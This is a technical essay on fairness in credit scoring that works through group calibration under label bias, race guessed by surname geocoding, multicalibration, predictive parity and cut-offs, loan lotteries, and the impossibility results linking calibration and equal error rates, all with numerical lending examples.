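In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) assume that errors in the recorded outcomes depend only on the true outcome and the group. They show that if the error rates are equal across groups, a score that satisfies sufficiency on the recorded outcomes also satisfies it on the true ones. If the rates differ, it generally does not.

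Their remedy adds a training penalty for any link between group and true outcome that remains once the score is known. It estimates this link from the recorded outcomes and their error rates. In one test, they corrupted one group's labels in the Adult income data. Ordinary training gave a sufficiency gap of 0.029, and the penalty cut this to 0.016 without harming the ranking. A model trained on the correct labels had a gap of 0.013. Unlike per-group Platt scaling, this method does not require an applicant's group to compute the score.

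That result used the true error rates, and correct labels to choose between models, and a lender normally has neither. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the error rates instead, fairness still generally improved but the gains in performance were limited. None of their eight data sets concerns loans. For a lender, a simpler course is to have staff recheck a random sample of recorded defaults and repayments in each group, which gives estimates of e and f. Solving the equation above for r then corrects the recorded rates:

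r = (recorded rate − e)/(1 − e − f).

### Curves that go out of date

Even when records are accurate, the usual 24-month window means that the newest borrowers with complete outcomes applied two years ago. *Credit Scores* (2024) allows for this delay when it tests a machine-learning model on American credit files, predicting defaults for the second quarter of 2008 with a model trained on data from the second quarter of 2006. It also finds that a widely used credit score had an average AUC of about 85 percent but became notably worse at ranking borrowers during the 2007–2009 crisis.

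A recession that doubles everyone's odds of default lowers the log-odds of repaying by 0.69, so a predicted 95 percent becomes about 90 percent. If it affects all groups equally, every α is wrong by the same amount, and the lender can apply the same correction to all of them. If one group works mostly in an industry that collapses, its correct α changes more than the others, and sufficiency fails even if the curves were perfect when the lender fitted them. If the score becomes worse at ranking borrowers, the old β is too large.

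Refitting often on recent loans can remedy this, but it leaves fewer defaults in each fit. Using one year of data instead of four doubles the standard error. A lender with a small group can keep an older estimate of β and update only α, or shrink the group's recent change towards the change among all borrowers.

### Race guessed from surnames and addresses

Where loan records lack race, analysts guess it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

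P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40 percent of people with some surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The products are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which add up to 1.4, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.8/1.4, or 57 percent.

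The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which violates the assumption.

A more basic difficulty is that surnames are weak evidence of whether an American is Black or white. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, note that of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, Jackson is the only one held mostly by Black people, at 53 percent. They tested BISG on pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had stated their race. For every Black owner it identified correctly, BISG made more than two errors about who was Black.

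Errors of this kind make the groups look more alike, because each guessed group contains members of the other. Xin and colleagues compared guesses with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, using a version of BISG that also includes first names. Among Black and white voters who received one of those two labels, 77 percent of those labelled Black and 11 percent of those labelled white were Black. At a credit score of 650, 39 percent of Black and 53 percent of white borrowers avoid serious delinquency. If the labelled groups at that score had the same racial makeup as in the voter data, about 42 percent of those labelled Black and 51 percent of those labelled white would avoid it. The measured gap would be 9 points instead of 14, and in log-odds, δ would shrink from −0.57 to −0.37.

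A lender who fitted a separate curve for each guessed label would calibrate the score within the labelled groups but not within the actual groups. White applicants labelled Black would get a prediction of 42 percent when their true rate is 53, and Black applicants labelled white would get 51 percent when theirs is 39.

This arithmetic assumes that people with wrong labels repay like others of their race. Greenwald and colleagues found that the errors correlate with income and education. BISG tends to mislabel people as Black in poorer areas and to miss Black people in richer ones, so measured gaps can be too small or too large. In applications from an online marketplace for business loans, the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points using BISG and 2.3 points using race judged from photographs. In North Carolina, Xin and colleagues found that using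 guessed race raised the measured gap in car insurance premiums between Black and white drivers from $2.66 to $3.42 a month. Premiums in that data set varied only by zip code, age and sex, so a guess based partly on address would inevitably reflect differences between places. Credit scores do not use addresses, so the insurance result is a weaker guide to lending.

Using BISG's probabilities directly does not solve the problem. Analysts commonly either assign people to a race when its probability exceeds a threshold or count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, cite proof that both methods can give wrong answers however much data the analyst has. Coots and colleagues used the probabilities as weights and got similar results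 when they instead assigned everyone their most likely race, but this is only mildly reassuring because both versions rest on the same guesses. Their finding that a model that included race was calibrated for every group also refers to guessed groups.

If the analyst knows the error rates, and the errors are unrelated to repayment, dividing the measured gap by the difference in group shares gives the true gap. In the example, 9.3/(0.77 − 0.11) is about 14. If the errors may be related to repayment, a range of gaps is consistent with the data, and Xin and colleagues describe methods that report this range instead of a single number. They also describe a method that uses surnames to correct the estimate. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, place and other recorded facts.

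### Why VantageScore found no bias

A disagreement about VantageScore 4.0 is a good example of what guessed race can hide. VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) compares default rates by race for the score on credit cards and first mortgages. It divides the scores into 17 bands and, within each band, tests whether Black or Hispanic borrowers default at a different rate from the whole population. No band failed for either group, and the company concluded there was no evidence of bias. In its 2022 assessment, VantageScore again gave the score a "Pass" for both groups.

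To explain the conflict with their own results, Bakker and colleagues repeated the company's more recent analysis on their data. The gaps disappeared when they replaced each person's self-reported race with the racial make-up of that person's zip code.

Zip codes predict race much less accurately than BISG. Suppose the average Black borrower lives in a zip code that is 45 percent Black and the average white borrower lives in one that is 10 percent Black. If repayment depends only on race and score, the gap of 14 points at a score of 650 shrinks to 14 × (0.45 − 0.10), or about 5 points. This dilution would not hide the whole gap, so differences in repayment between places probably offset the rest.

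The 2018 test was also poorly suited to detecting a moderate gap spread across many score bands. A band failed only if its test statistic exceeded 8.844, the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.84 raised to allow for 17 tests. The higher threshold guards against false alarms in single bands but makes smaller gaps harder to detect. Of the 34 tests for Black borrowers, eight exceeded 3.84, when about two would be expected to by chance. The statistics do not show which way the rates differed, but eight is too many to support a claim of no difference. A single regression over all scores, with terms for the group, would have been a stronger test, though it would still have relied on zip codes.

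### Groups that overlap

Separate Platt curves require each applicant to belong to exactly one group. A lender who fits one set of curves by sex and another by race has two corrected scores for each person and no rule for choosing between them. Fitting a curve for each combination of traits avoids this, but the groups soon become small. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups. In a portfolio of 20,000 loans with 8 percent defaults, a group with 1 percent of the loans has 200 loans and, at that rate, 16 defaults. The 95 percent confidence interval for its default rate is about 5 to 13 percent.

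A regression with a separate term for each trait needs far fewer parameters. On the fitting data, it makes the average prediction right for women, each racial group and each age band, but not for intersections of these groups, such as young Hispanic women.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, handles overlapping groups by correcting them in turn:

1. List the groups, which may overlap, and choose the largest error to tolerate.
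2. Sort the borrowers in each group into bins by predicted chance of repaying.
3. Find a bin in some group where the actual repayment rate differs from the average prediction by more than the tolerance, and add the difference to the prediction of everyone in it.
4. Sort everyone again by their new predictions, and repeat until no such bin remains.

In this example, a score gives the same 80 percent to four equally large sets of borrowers. The lender lists women, men, the young and the old as groups.

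| | Actually repay | Original score | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 70% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Older women | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Young men | 80% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Older men | 90% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The correction by sex puts women and men in different bins. The young borrowers with a prediction of 75 percent are then all women, so the lender lowers their prediction to 70 percent, although nobody listed young women as a group. But in the earlier example where young women and older men repaid at 70 percent and the others at 90, each listed group averages 80 percent, so the procedure makes no correction unless the lender also lists young women as a group.

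The procedure must end because each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. Correcting a gap of d in a bin that holds a share m of all borrowers lowers the score by md². If the procedure corrects only gaps of at least 5 percentage points in bins that hold at least 1 percent of borrowers, each step lowers the score by at least 0.000025. Starting from a score of 0.07, it therefore takes at most 2,800 steps.

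Multicalibration does not solve the shortage of defaults. A group with 16 defaults has even fewer in each bin, whereas a Platt curve uses all 16 to estimate two numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which multicalibration needed far more data than standard corrections. In their own experiments on four tabular data sets, it clearly reduced the sufficiency gap only on the Adult data, from 0.029 to 0.017, and it lowered the AUC there from 0.90 to 0.79. The gap grew on two other sets, and on the two smallest the AUC fell to 0.5, which means the scores ranked people no better than chance.

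These experiments are a harsh test because the training labels contained deliberate errors, and the method had to learn from labels produced by an attempt to correct them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how it would perform on a large lender's accurate records. A lender with few defaults in each intersection would be safer starting with the regression that has a term for each trait. It could then add terms for the intersections, shrunk towards zero, so that the estimate for each intersection departs from the common pattern only as far as the default data support.

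## From a calibrated score to a loan decision

A lender who has calibrated a score within each group will usually approve everyone above some cut-off. The score then satisfies sufficiency, but the decisions generally violate predictive parity, the requirement that PPV and FOR be equal across groups, because the cut-off gives applicants with different scores the same decision. By contrast, Benger and Ligett note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that if a score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision based on the score alone.

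### A single cut-off on a perfectly calibrated score

Suppose a score takes only the values 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 and is exactly calibrated in both groups. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves every applicant who scores 0.80 or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 | 100, 300, 600 | 400, 400, 200 |
| Of whom would repay | 60, 240, 570 | 240, 320, 190 |
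| Base rate | 87% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 90% | 60% |
| PPV | 810/900 = 0.90 | 510/600 = 0.85 |
| FOR | 60/100 = 0.60 | 240/400 = 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 810/870 = 0.93 | 510/750 = 0.68 |
| False positive rate | 90/130 = 0.69 | 90/250 = 0.36 |

Borrowers from group A repay more often than borrowers from group B, so the decisions violate predictive parity. The FORs match only because everyone the lender refuses has the same score. With a cut-off of 0.95, both PPVs are 0.95, but the FOR is 0.75 in group A and 0.70 in group B. The error rates also differ, as they usually do when a score is calibrated and the groups have different base rates.

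### Averages above the cut-off

PPV averages over everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it. Two-thirds of group A's approved applicants have a score of 0.95, so the group's PPV is (600 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.80)/900 = 0.90. In group B only one-third do, so the PPV is (200 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.80)/600 = 0.85. Yet the lender held both groups to the same standard, and in each group 80 percent of applicants with the lowest approved score repay. The PPVs differ because group A has a larger share of approved applicants well above the cut-off, a problem known as infra-marginality.

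The problem matters because investigators use such averages to look for discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes the reasoning behind these "outcome tests". If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender seems to have approved only exceptionally qualified minority applicants. By this reasoning, the lender in the example above would appear to discriminate against group A.

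An outcome test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose that, among applicants with a score of 0.80, the lender approves all 300 from group A but only 100 of the 400 from group B. Group B's PPV rises to (190 + 80)/300 = 0.90, which matches group A's, so the test detects no discrimination.

Simoiu and colleagues proposed a test that jointly estimates each group's cut-off and distribution of risk. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make ordinary outcome tests misleading in practice. Infra-marginality is also why Coots and colleagues compared profits instead of default rates.

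Another remedy is to compare the groups' repayment rates only among people at the cut-off. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) shows that a score passes this comparison if the groups repay at equal rates at every score value. It adds that calibration errors elsewhere on the scale don't affect who gets approved, as long as repayment rises with the score. A lender that only approves or refuses loans therefore needs its Platt curves to be accurate near the cut-off, while one that also sets interest rates needs them to be accurate for everyone it approves.

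### Why one cut-off earns the most

Suppose the lender earns $2,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $6,000 on each default. The expected profit from an applicant with a calibrated score s is 2,000s − 6,000(1 − s) dollars, which is positive if s is above 0.75. In general, if a repaid loan gains g and a default loses l, lending is profitable on average when

s > l/(g + l).

At these prices, a loan to someone with a score of 0.60 loses $1,200 on average, while loans at 0.80 and 0.95 earn $400 and $1,600. Total profit is the sum of the profits on individual loans, so the lender maximises its expected value by approving every applicant with a positive expected profit and no others. A higher cut-off for group B would reject applicants whose loans earn $400 on average, and a lower one would add loans that lose money on average. The formula omits group membership because a group-calibrated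 score already accounts for the link between group and repayment.

The argument fails without group calibration. In the earlier two-group example with Platt curves, a corrected cut-off of 0.75 corresponded to raw cut-offs of 0.75 in one group and 0.87 in the other, so a single raw cut-off would have cost the lender money. The credit case study in *Classification* treats "maximum profit", which allows a different cut-off for each group, and "single threshold" as separate strategies. If the score were calibrated by group, the two strategies would be the same.

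The ratio of l to g must also be the same for everyone. If one group's loans have less collateral behind them, the lender loses more on each default, and the most profitable cut-off for that group is higher. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention other exceptions. A risk-averse lender might treat groups differently if it is less certain about one of them, and a society might accept different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. They also acknowledge that the best cut-off for a bank may not be the best for the public. They still consider a single cut-off a natural starting point because it applies the same standard to everyone.

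### What equal PPV requires

In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) worked out the most profitable decisions for a lender who must have equal PPVs across groups. Their method fixes a target PPV and finds the largest set of applicants in each group who repay at that rate on average. The largest set is the most profitable because the PPV determines the average profit per loan. The lender then compares the possible targets and picks the most profitable.

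If the target is above a group's base rate, the largest set of applicants the lender can approve is everyone who scores above some cut-off. If the target is below the base rate, the lender has to lower the average score of those it approves. The largest set is then everyone who scores below an upper limit, so the lender approves the group's worst risks and refuses its best.

In the three-score example, lowering group A's PPV to match group B's 0.85 would have this effect, because 87 percent of group A repay. The lender would approve group A's riskiest 800 applicants and refuse 200 who score 0.95. Raising group B's PPV to 0.90 is more profitable, and the lender can do it by approving only 100 of the group's 400 applicants who score 0.80, which is the same policy that the outcome test failed to detect.

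Simulations by Baumann and colleagues gave similar results. In one, the base rates were 39 and 60 percent, and the most profitable single cut-off was 0.30. Requiring equal PPV raised the cut-off for the disadvantaged group to 0.44 and lowered it for the other group to 0.08. When they made the advantaged group a tenth as large as the other, the best policy was to refuse advantaged applicants whose chance of repaying exceeded 0.84. Requiring equal PPV or equal FOR can hurt the disadvantaged group, even though it sounds protective. On the COMPAS data, either requirement mostly led to more detentions of non-white defendants.

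### The pairs of PPV and FOR a group can reach

Predictive parity requires equal FORs as well. To find out when both are possible, write p for a group's PPV, q for its FOR, μ for its approval rate and π for its base rate. Every repayer is either approved or refused, so

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

At a fixed approval rate, a higher PPV therefore means a lower FOR. Benger and Ligett show that the lender gets the best of both by approving from the top score down, with a lottery at the last score if there isn't room for everyone. In group A, approving everyone at 0.95 and some of those at 0.80 gives

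p = 0.80 + 0.09/μ,

where 0.09 is the share of applicants at 0.95 (0.6) times their lead over 0.80 (0.15). As the approval rate rises from 60 to 90 percent, the PPV falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the FOR from 0.75 to 0.60. Plotting these best pairs for every approval rate traces the boundary of what the group can reach.

The lender can also deliberately do worse by deciding some cases by this rule and the rest by a lottery with the same approval rate. As the lottery's share of cases grows, the pair moves in a straight line from the boundary towards (π, π), the result of a pure lottery. The lender can achieve every pair between that point and the boundary for the group.

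Predictive parity is possible at any pair of PPV and FOR values that both groups can reach. Their common PPV can't be below the higher base rate, and their common FOR can't be above the lower base rate. In the example, the common PPV must be between 0.87 and 0.95, and the common FOR between 0.60 and 0.75.

At a common PPV of 0.90, group A can have a FOR of 0.60, but group B's lowest possible FOR is 480/700, or about 0.69. The lender therefore has to raise group A's FOR to match. Baumann and colleagues suggest refusing some people above the cut-off at random. If the lender refuses 40 of the 900 people above the cut-off in group A this way, the PPV stays at 0.90, because those 40 would repay at the same average rate as the rest. Of the 140 people now refused in group A, 96 would have repaid, so the FOR is 0.69.

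About 27 of the 40 unlucky applicants have scores of 0.95, while the lender approves others from their group at 0.80. Baumann and colleagues call this within-group unfairness and prove that the best decisions under sufficiency cause it in every group but one. The exception is where the groups' boundaries cross, because both groups can then use their best rule.

In the example, the boundaries cross at a PPV of 0.91 and a FOR of 0.69, the most profitable pair that satisfies predictive parity. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.95 and chooses by lottery among those who score 0.80. No applicant is rejected while a lower-scoring member of their own group is approved, but an applicant who scores 0.80 has a 73 percent chance of a loan in group A and an 18 percent chance in group B.

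| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | PPV in A and B | FOR in A and B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 900 | 600 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.60 | $1,560,000 |
| Equal PPV | 900 | 300 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.69 | $1,440,000 |
| Predictive parity at a PPV of 0.90 | 860 | 300 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.69 | $1,392,000 |
| Most profitable predictive parity | 818 | 273 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.69, 0.69 | $1,396,000 |

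Compared with a single cut-off, the most profitable form of predictive parity reduces the lender's profit by about 10 percent. Group B loses more than half of its loans, and nobody in either group gets a loan that the single cut-off would have denied them.

### The result for American credit scores

Baumann and colleagues assume that scores spread continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1. Benger and Ligett solve the problem for scores with a finite number of values, such as a bank's rating classes. They prove that the best decisions lie on the boundary of the region the groups share, however the two kinds of error are weighted. Their algorithm follows this boundary piece by piece, solving a quadratic equation on each piece. Its only inputs are the calibrated scores and how common each one is in each group.

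One study tested its method on the Federal Reserve's credit score data for white and Black people, matching each score to the actual repayment rate for that score within each group. The unconstrained policy approved everyone with at least an even chance of avoiding serious delinquency.

| | One cut-off at 0.5 | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, white | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| PPV, Black | 0.79 | 0.91 |
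| FOR, white | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| FOR, Black | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.8819 | 0.8676 |

Accuracy, the share of people for whom the decision matches the outcome, fell by only 1.4 percentage points. But overall accuracy mostly reflects decisions about white applicants, since Black applicants make up only about 12 percent of the two groups combined. Approval rates show the effect better. Calculated from the published figures, the group sizes and the equation for π, the approval rate falls from about 32 to 15 percent for Black people and from about 79 to 77 percent for white people. As in the three-score example, most of the harm falls on the disadvantaged group.

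The best policy for Black applicants is an ordinary cut-off. The pair for white applicants lies inside the region achievable for that group, so no cut-off produces it and the lender has to decide partly at random.

These figures would be different for a real lender. A cut-off of 0.5 counts a default as equal to rejecting a borrower who would have repaid. *Classification* assumes for illustration that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, which would raise the cut-off to about 0.86. Both PPVs would then be above 0.86, and the gap between them would probably be smaller.

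The method also assumes perfect group calibration. Benger and Ligett prove that if the scores are off by at most ε, the PPVs and the FORs can each differ between groups by up to 2ε. A Platt curve that is off by four percentage points at some score could leave a gap of eight, though the gaps in their experiments were usually much smaller. On census income data, with scores calibrated separately for men and women, the average PPV gap fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, while accuracy fell only from 0.8190 to 0.8167.

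Predictive parity is harder to achieve with more groups, because every group must be able to reach the same pair of predictive values. If no pair is achievable for every group, only degenerate solutions remain. One is to approve everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B, as the earlier cut-off on base-rate scores did.

### Deciding loans by lottery

Many people will object to a bank refusing good applicants at random. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects three objections to similar lotteries that equalise error rates. They waste information that the decision maker already has. They are unfair within a group, because the people who lose out are unlucky rather than the hardest to judge. They can also make one group worse off without helping the other. All three apply to the 40 refusals in group A, which don't get anyone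 in group B a loan.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that fairness sometimes requires randomness when many people have a claim to something scarce, and that a well-designed lottery need not reduce predictive performance much. This is a reasonable case for a fund that can support only some of its qualified applicants, but a weak defence of using lotteries to achieve predictive parity, because a lender with enough capital can approve everyone above the cut-off. Lotteries used for predictive parity also give people with the same score different chances of approval depending on their group.

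Benger and Ligett's mixture of a cut-off and a pure lottery could produce the same PPV of 0.90 and FOR of 0.69 in group A as the coin flip. It would refuse only about 11 people with a score of 0.95 instead of 27, but it would approve about 12 people with a score of 0.60, whom the coin flip would refuse. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) warns that loans people can't afford can do them severe harm. The coin flip avoids that harm, but the lender doesn't learn how applicants below the cut-off would repay.

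One of two ways to avoid a lottery is to let the algorithm abstain from some decisions, as in earlier work that Benger and Ligett cite. In the example, the lender could approve everyone at 0.95, refuse everyone at 0.60 and send those at 0.80 to a human reviewer. Among the automatic decisions, the PPV would be 0.95 and the FOR 0.60 in both groups. But the reviewer still has to decide 700 cases, and the final decisions may violate predictive parity again.

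Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose instead collecting more information about the people or groups whom the model finds hardest to classify. On data about poverty in Mexico and income in the United States, this gave both groups lower error rates than lotteries did for the same total amount of information. A lender might ask applicants with short credit histories for bank statements. Suppose the statements show that half of group B's applicants with a score of 0.80 have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other half 65 percent. The lender then approves 400 people from group B instead of 600, but its expected profit from them rises from $480,000 to $640,000, before the cost of the checks. The extra information improves the lender's decisions but doesn't make the PPVs equal, because group B's becomes 0.95, which is now higher than group A's.

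### A PPV gap does not measure group calibration

The score in the example is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its PPV gap depends on the cut-off. The gap is zero at a cut-off of 0.95 and 5 percentage points at 0.80. If the lender approves everyone, it is 12 points, the difference between the base rates. Recalibration could not improve this score, so a large PPV gap is not evidence that it needs correcting.

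A small gap in PPV between the groups is not evidence of calibration either. Suppose that 350 of group B's 400 applicants at 0.80 would repay instead of 320. The score underestimates their repayment rate by 7.5 percentage points, and it violates sufficiency because group A applicants with the same score repay at 80 percent. But group B's PPV at the 0.80 cut-off is now (190 + 350)/600 = 0.90, the same as group A's, so the gap is zero.

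A study that measures sufficiency as a PPV gap, as Kozodoi and colleagues do in their benchmark on seven credit data sets, therefore tests decisions at one cut-off rather than the score's calibration within each group. Per-group Platt scaling could calibrate the score perfectly in every group and still rank poorly on that measure, so the right test of group calibration is each group's calibration curve.

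## Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates and equal approval rates

When groups repay at different rates, group calibration conflicts with independence and, unless the score is perfect, with separation. Both conflicts follow from the arithmetic of averages, so they affect a per-group Platt score as much as any other. A lender can still use a calibrated score and make decisions with equal error rates, for instance, if it uses different cut-offs for different groups or discards some of its information.

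### Base rates and score distributions

Under group calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate. If 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B repay, the average scores are 0.80 and 0.60, so the groups can't have the same distribution of scores. This conflict arises whenever the base rates differ, even with a perfect score, which gives a 1 to 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B. It also arises with a score that satisfies sufficiency but isn't a probability. Replacing each score value with the repayment rate at that value makes the score calibrated, and if the groups had the same distribution before, they would still have it afterward, which calibration rules out.

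Calibration also constrains approval rates. An applicant with a score of 0.8 clears 80 percent of the possible cut-offs between 0 and 1, so a group's average score equals its approval rate averaged over all cut-offs. Under calibration, that average score also equals the group's base rate, so the gap in approval rates, averaged over all cut-offs, must equal the gap in base rates, here 20 points. At any one cut-off, the gap in approval rates may be larger, smaller or zero.

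A lender can always approve equal shares of both groups by using different cut-offs, but it can't also achieve predictive parity (equal PPV and equal FOR) if the groups' base rates differ. The approval rate, PPV and FOR together determine a group's base rate, so if all three matched, the base rates would match too. The lender can still equalize PPV alone. Suppose it approves half of each group and 95 percent of the approved applicants repay in both. Out of 1,000 applicants per group, it then refuses 325 good borrowers in A and 125 in B, so the FORs are 65 and 25 percent.

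### Average scores of repayers and defaulters

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that calibration conflicts even with a weaker requirement than separation, which is that repayers have the same average score in every group, and likewise defaulters. Write p for a group's base rate, R for the average score of its repayers and D for the average score of its defaulters. The group's overall average is pR + (1 − p)D, and calibration makes this equal to p:

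pR + (1 − p)D = p.

Solving for D gives D = (1 − R) × p/(1 − p). In group A, where p is 0.8, D is 4(1 − R). In group B, where p is 0.6, D is 1.5(1 − R). If repayers have an average score of 0.90 in both groups, defaulters average 0.40 in A and 0.15 in B. The two groups can have the same R and the same D only when R = 1 and D = 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

A calibrated score can therefore have equal averages across groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make the two lines coincide, but they don't guarantee equal averages. If the score separates good borrowers from bad ones better in one group, the groups occupy different points on the shared line, and their averages still differ.

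The proof applies to any scoring method, whether it is an algorithm or a loan officer's judgment, and whether or not it uses group membership or randomness. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume the scorer knows the true repayment rate for every kind of applicant, so more accurate estimates of those rates would not remove the conflict. Only information that distinguishes applicants who now look identical could bring the score closer to perfect prediction.

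*The Pokémon Theorem* derives all three pairwise conflicts from one identity. For average scores, it says that the gap between groups A and B equals

p_B(R_A − R_B) + (1 − p_B)(D_A − D_B) + (p_A − p_B)(R_A − D_A).

The first two terms are the gaps among people with the same outcome, which separation sets to zero. The last is the gap in base rates multiplied by R_A − D_A, the average lead of repayers over defaulters in group A. The three conflicts follow when base rates differ:

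- **Independence and calibration:** Independence makes the gap in average scores zero, but calibration makes it p_A − p_B.
- **Separation and calibration:** Only the last term remains, and calibration makes it equal p_A − p_B. Repayers must therefore lead defaulters by a full point, which requires a perfect score.
- **Independence and separation:** The total and the first two terms are zero, so R_A − D_A is zero too. Applying the identity at every cut-off, with approval rates in place of average scores, shows that repayers and defaulters have identical score distributions. The score is useless.

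If the score satisfies sufficiency but is not a probability, the second conclusion holds once each score value is replaced with the outcome probability it corresponds to. The third conclusion depends on the outcome having only two values. *Classification* notes that independence and separation need not conflict if the lender distinguishes more outcomes, such as full repayment, late repayment and default.

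### Chouldechova's identity for loan decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict between separation and sufficiency takes a particularly simple form. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the error rates to the PPV and the base rate. Out of all applicants in a group, the approved repayers make up a share p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, and the approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing the second share by the first gives the number of defaulters per repayer among approved applicants, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

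FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The table applies this to the lender from the first section, which approved 750 of 1,000 applicants in a group where 800 would repay. Group B has a base rate of 60 percent.

| | Group A | Group B, matching A's PPV and TPR | Group B, matching A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
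| Base rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| TPR | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| FPR | 25% | 9.4% | 25% |
| PPV | 93.3% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Approval rate | 75% | 56% | 62.5% |

If both groups have the same PPV and TPR, a would-be defaulter in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Equalizing the error rates removes that difference but lowers group B's PPV to 84 percent. Group B cannot match both group A's PPV and its FPR, because group B's TPR would have to be 233 percent.

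The identity allows a few exceptions. If no approved applicant defaults, the PPV is 1 and the FPR is 0 in both groups, and the TPRs can match at any level. A very cautious lender might come close to this by refusing many good borrowers. The error rates and PPVs can also match if the lender approves only people who will default. If the FORs must match as well, the lender must approve either exactly the people who will repay or exactly the people who won't. No lender would want the second policy, but it is a counterexample to the claim in *Classification* that separation and sufficiency conflict for every decision with a non-zero FPR.

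Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, where a "positive" is a defendant labelled high risk. In the Florida data, 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. At any cut-off where the PPVs are equal, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe found that the labels were equally reliable for both groups. This largely accounts for ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk.

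### A calibrated score with equal error rates

These proofs apply both requirements to the same output. They show that one score can't satisfy both calibration and separation, and that one set of decisions can't satisfy both predictive parity and separation. They do not rule out a calibrated score that leads to decisions with equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) therefore requires the score to be calibrated and the decisions made with a cut-off to have equal error rates.

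The last column of the table provides an example. Suppose the lender gives each set of applicants a score equal to the share of them that repays. In group A, the 750 approved applicants get 0.933 and the 250 refused ones get 0.40. In group B, the 625 approved applicants get 0.84 and the 375 refused ones get 0.20. The score is calibrated in both groups, and a common cut-off of 0.75 produces a TPR of 87.5 percent and an FPR of 25 percent in each. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, because it concerns average scores rather than error rates at a cut-off, and repayers average 0.87 in group A but only 0.76 in group B.

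Per-group Platt scaling leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged, and a common cut-off on a lender's corrected score will usually give the two groups different error rates. The lender could discard information until the error rates match, as in the two-value score above, or use a separate cut-off for each group.

Separate cut-offs can always equalise the TPRs, if necessary with a lottery among applicants who score exactly at the cut-off. Equalising both error rates is harder. *Classification* explains that the lender can achieve a given TPR and FPR in both groups only if that pair lies under both ROC curves. If the curves don't cross at a useful point, the lender has to make worse decisions for one group, for instance by deciding some cases at random.

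*The Pokémon Theorem* measured the loss from exact separation on two income data sets and COMPAS, with ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, exact separation reduced the difference between TPR and FPR only for the group that was easier to predict. It doesn't make the score any better at recognising good borrowers in the group that is harder to predict.

### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

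Another compromise is to keep the score calibrated and require only one of the averages, R or D, to match. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* how to do this and why the result is unattractive. They treat 1 − R and D as false negative and false positive rates for scores. For a calibrated score, D always equals (1 − R) × p/(1 − p), so a more informative score lowers both rates.

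Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.90 in group A and 0.85 in group B, with base rates of 80 and 60 percent as before. Calibration then implies that defaulters average 0.40 in group A and 0.225 in group B. If the lender has no better score for group B, the only way to match the repayers' averages is to make group A's score worse. The method replaces the scores of randomly chosen group A applicants with the group's base rate, 0.80. Doing this for half of group A lowers its repayers' average to 0.85. The score stays calibrated because 80 percent of randomly chosen group A applicants repay.

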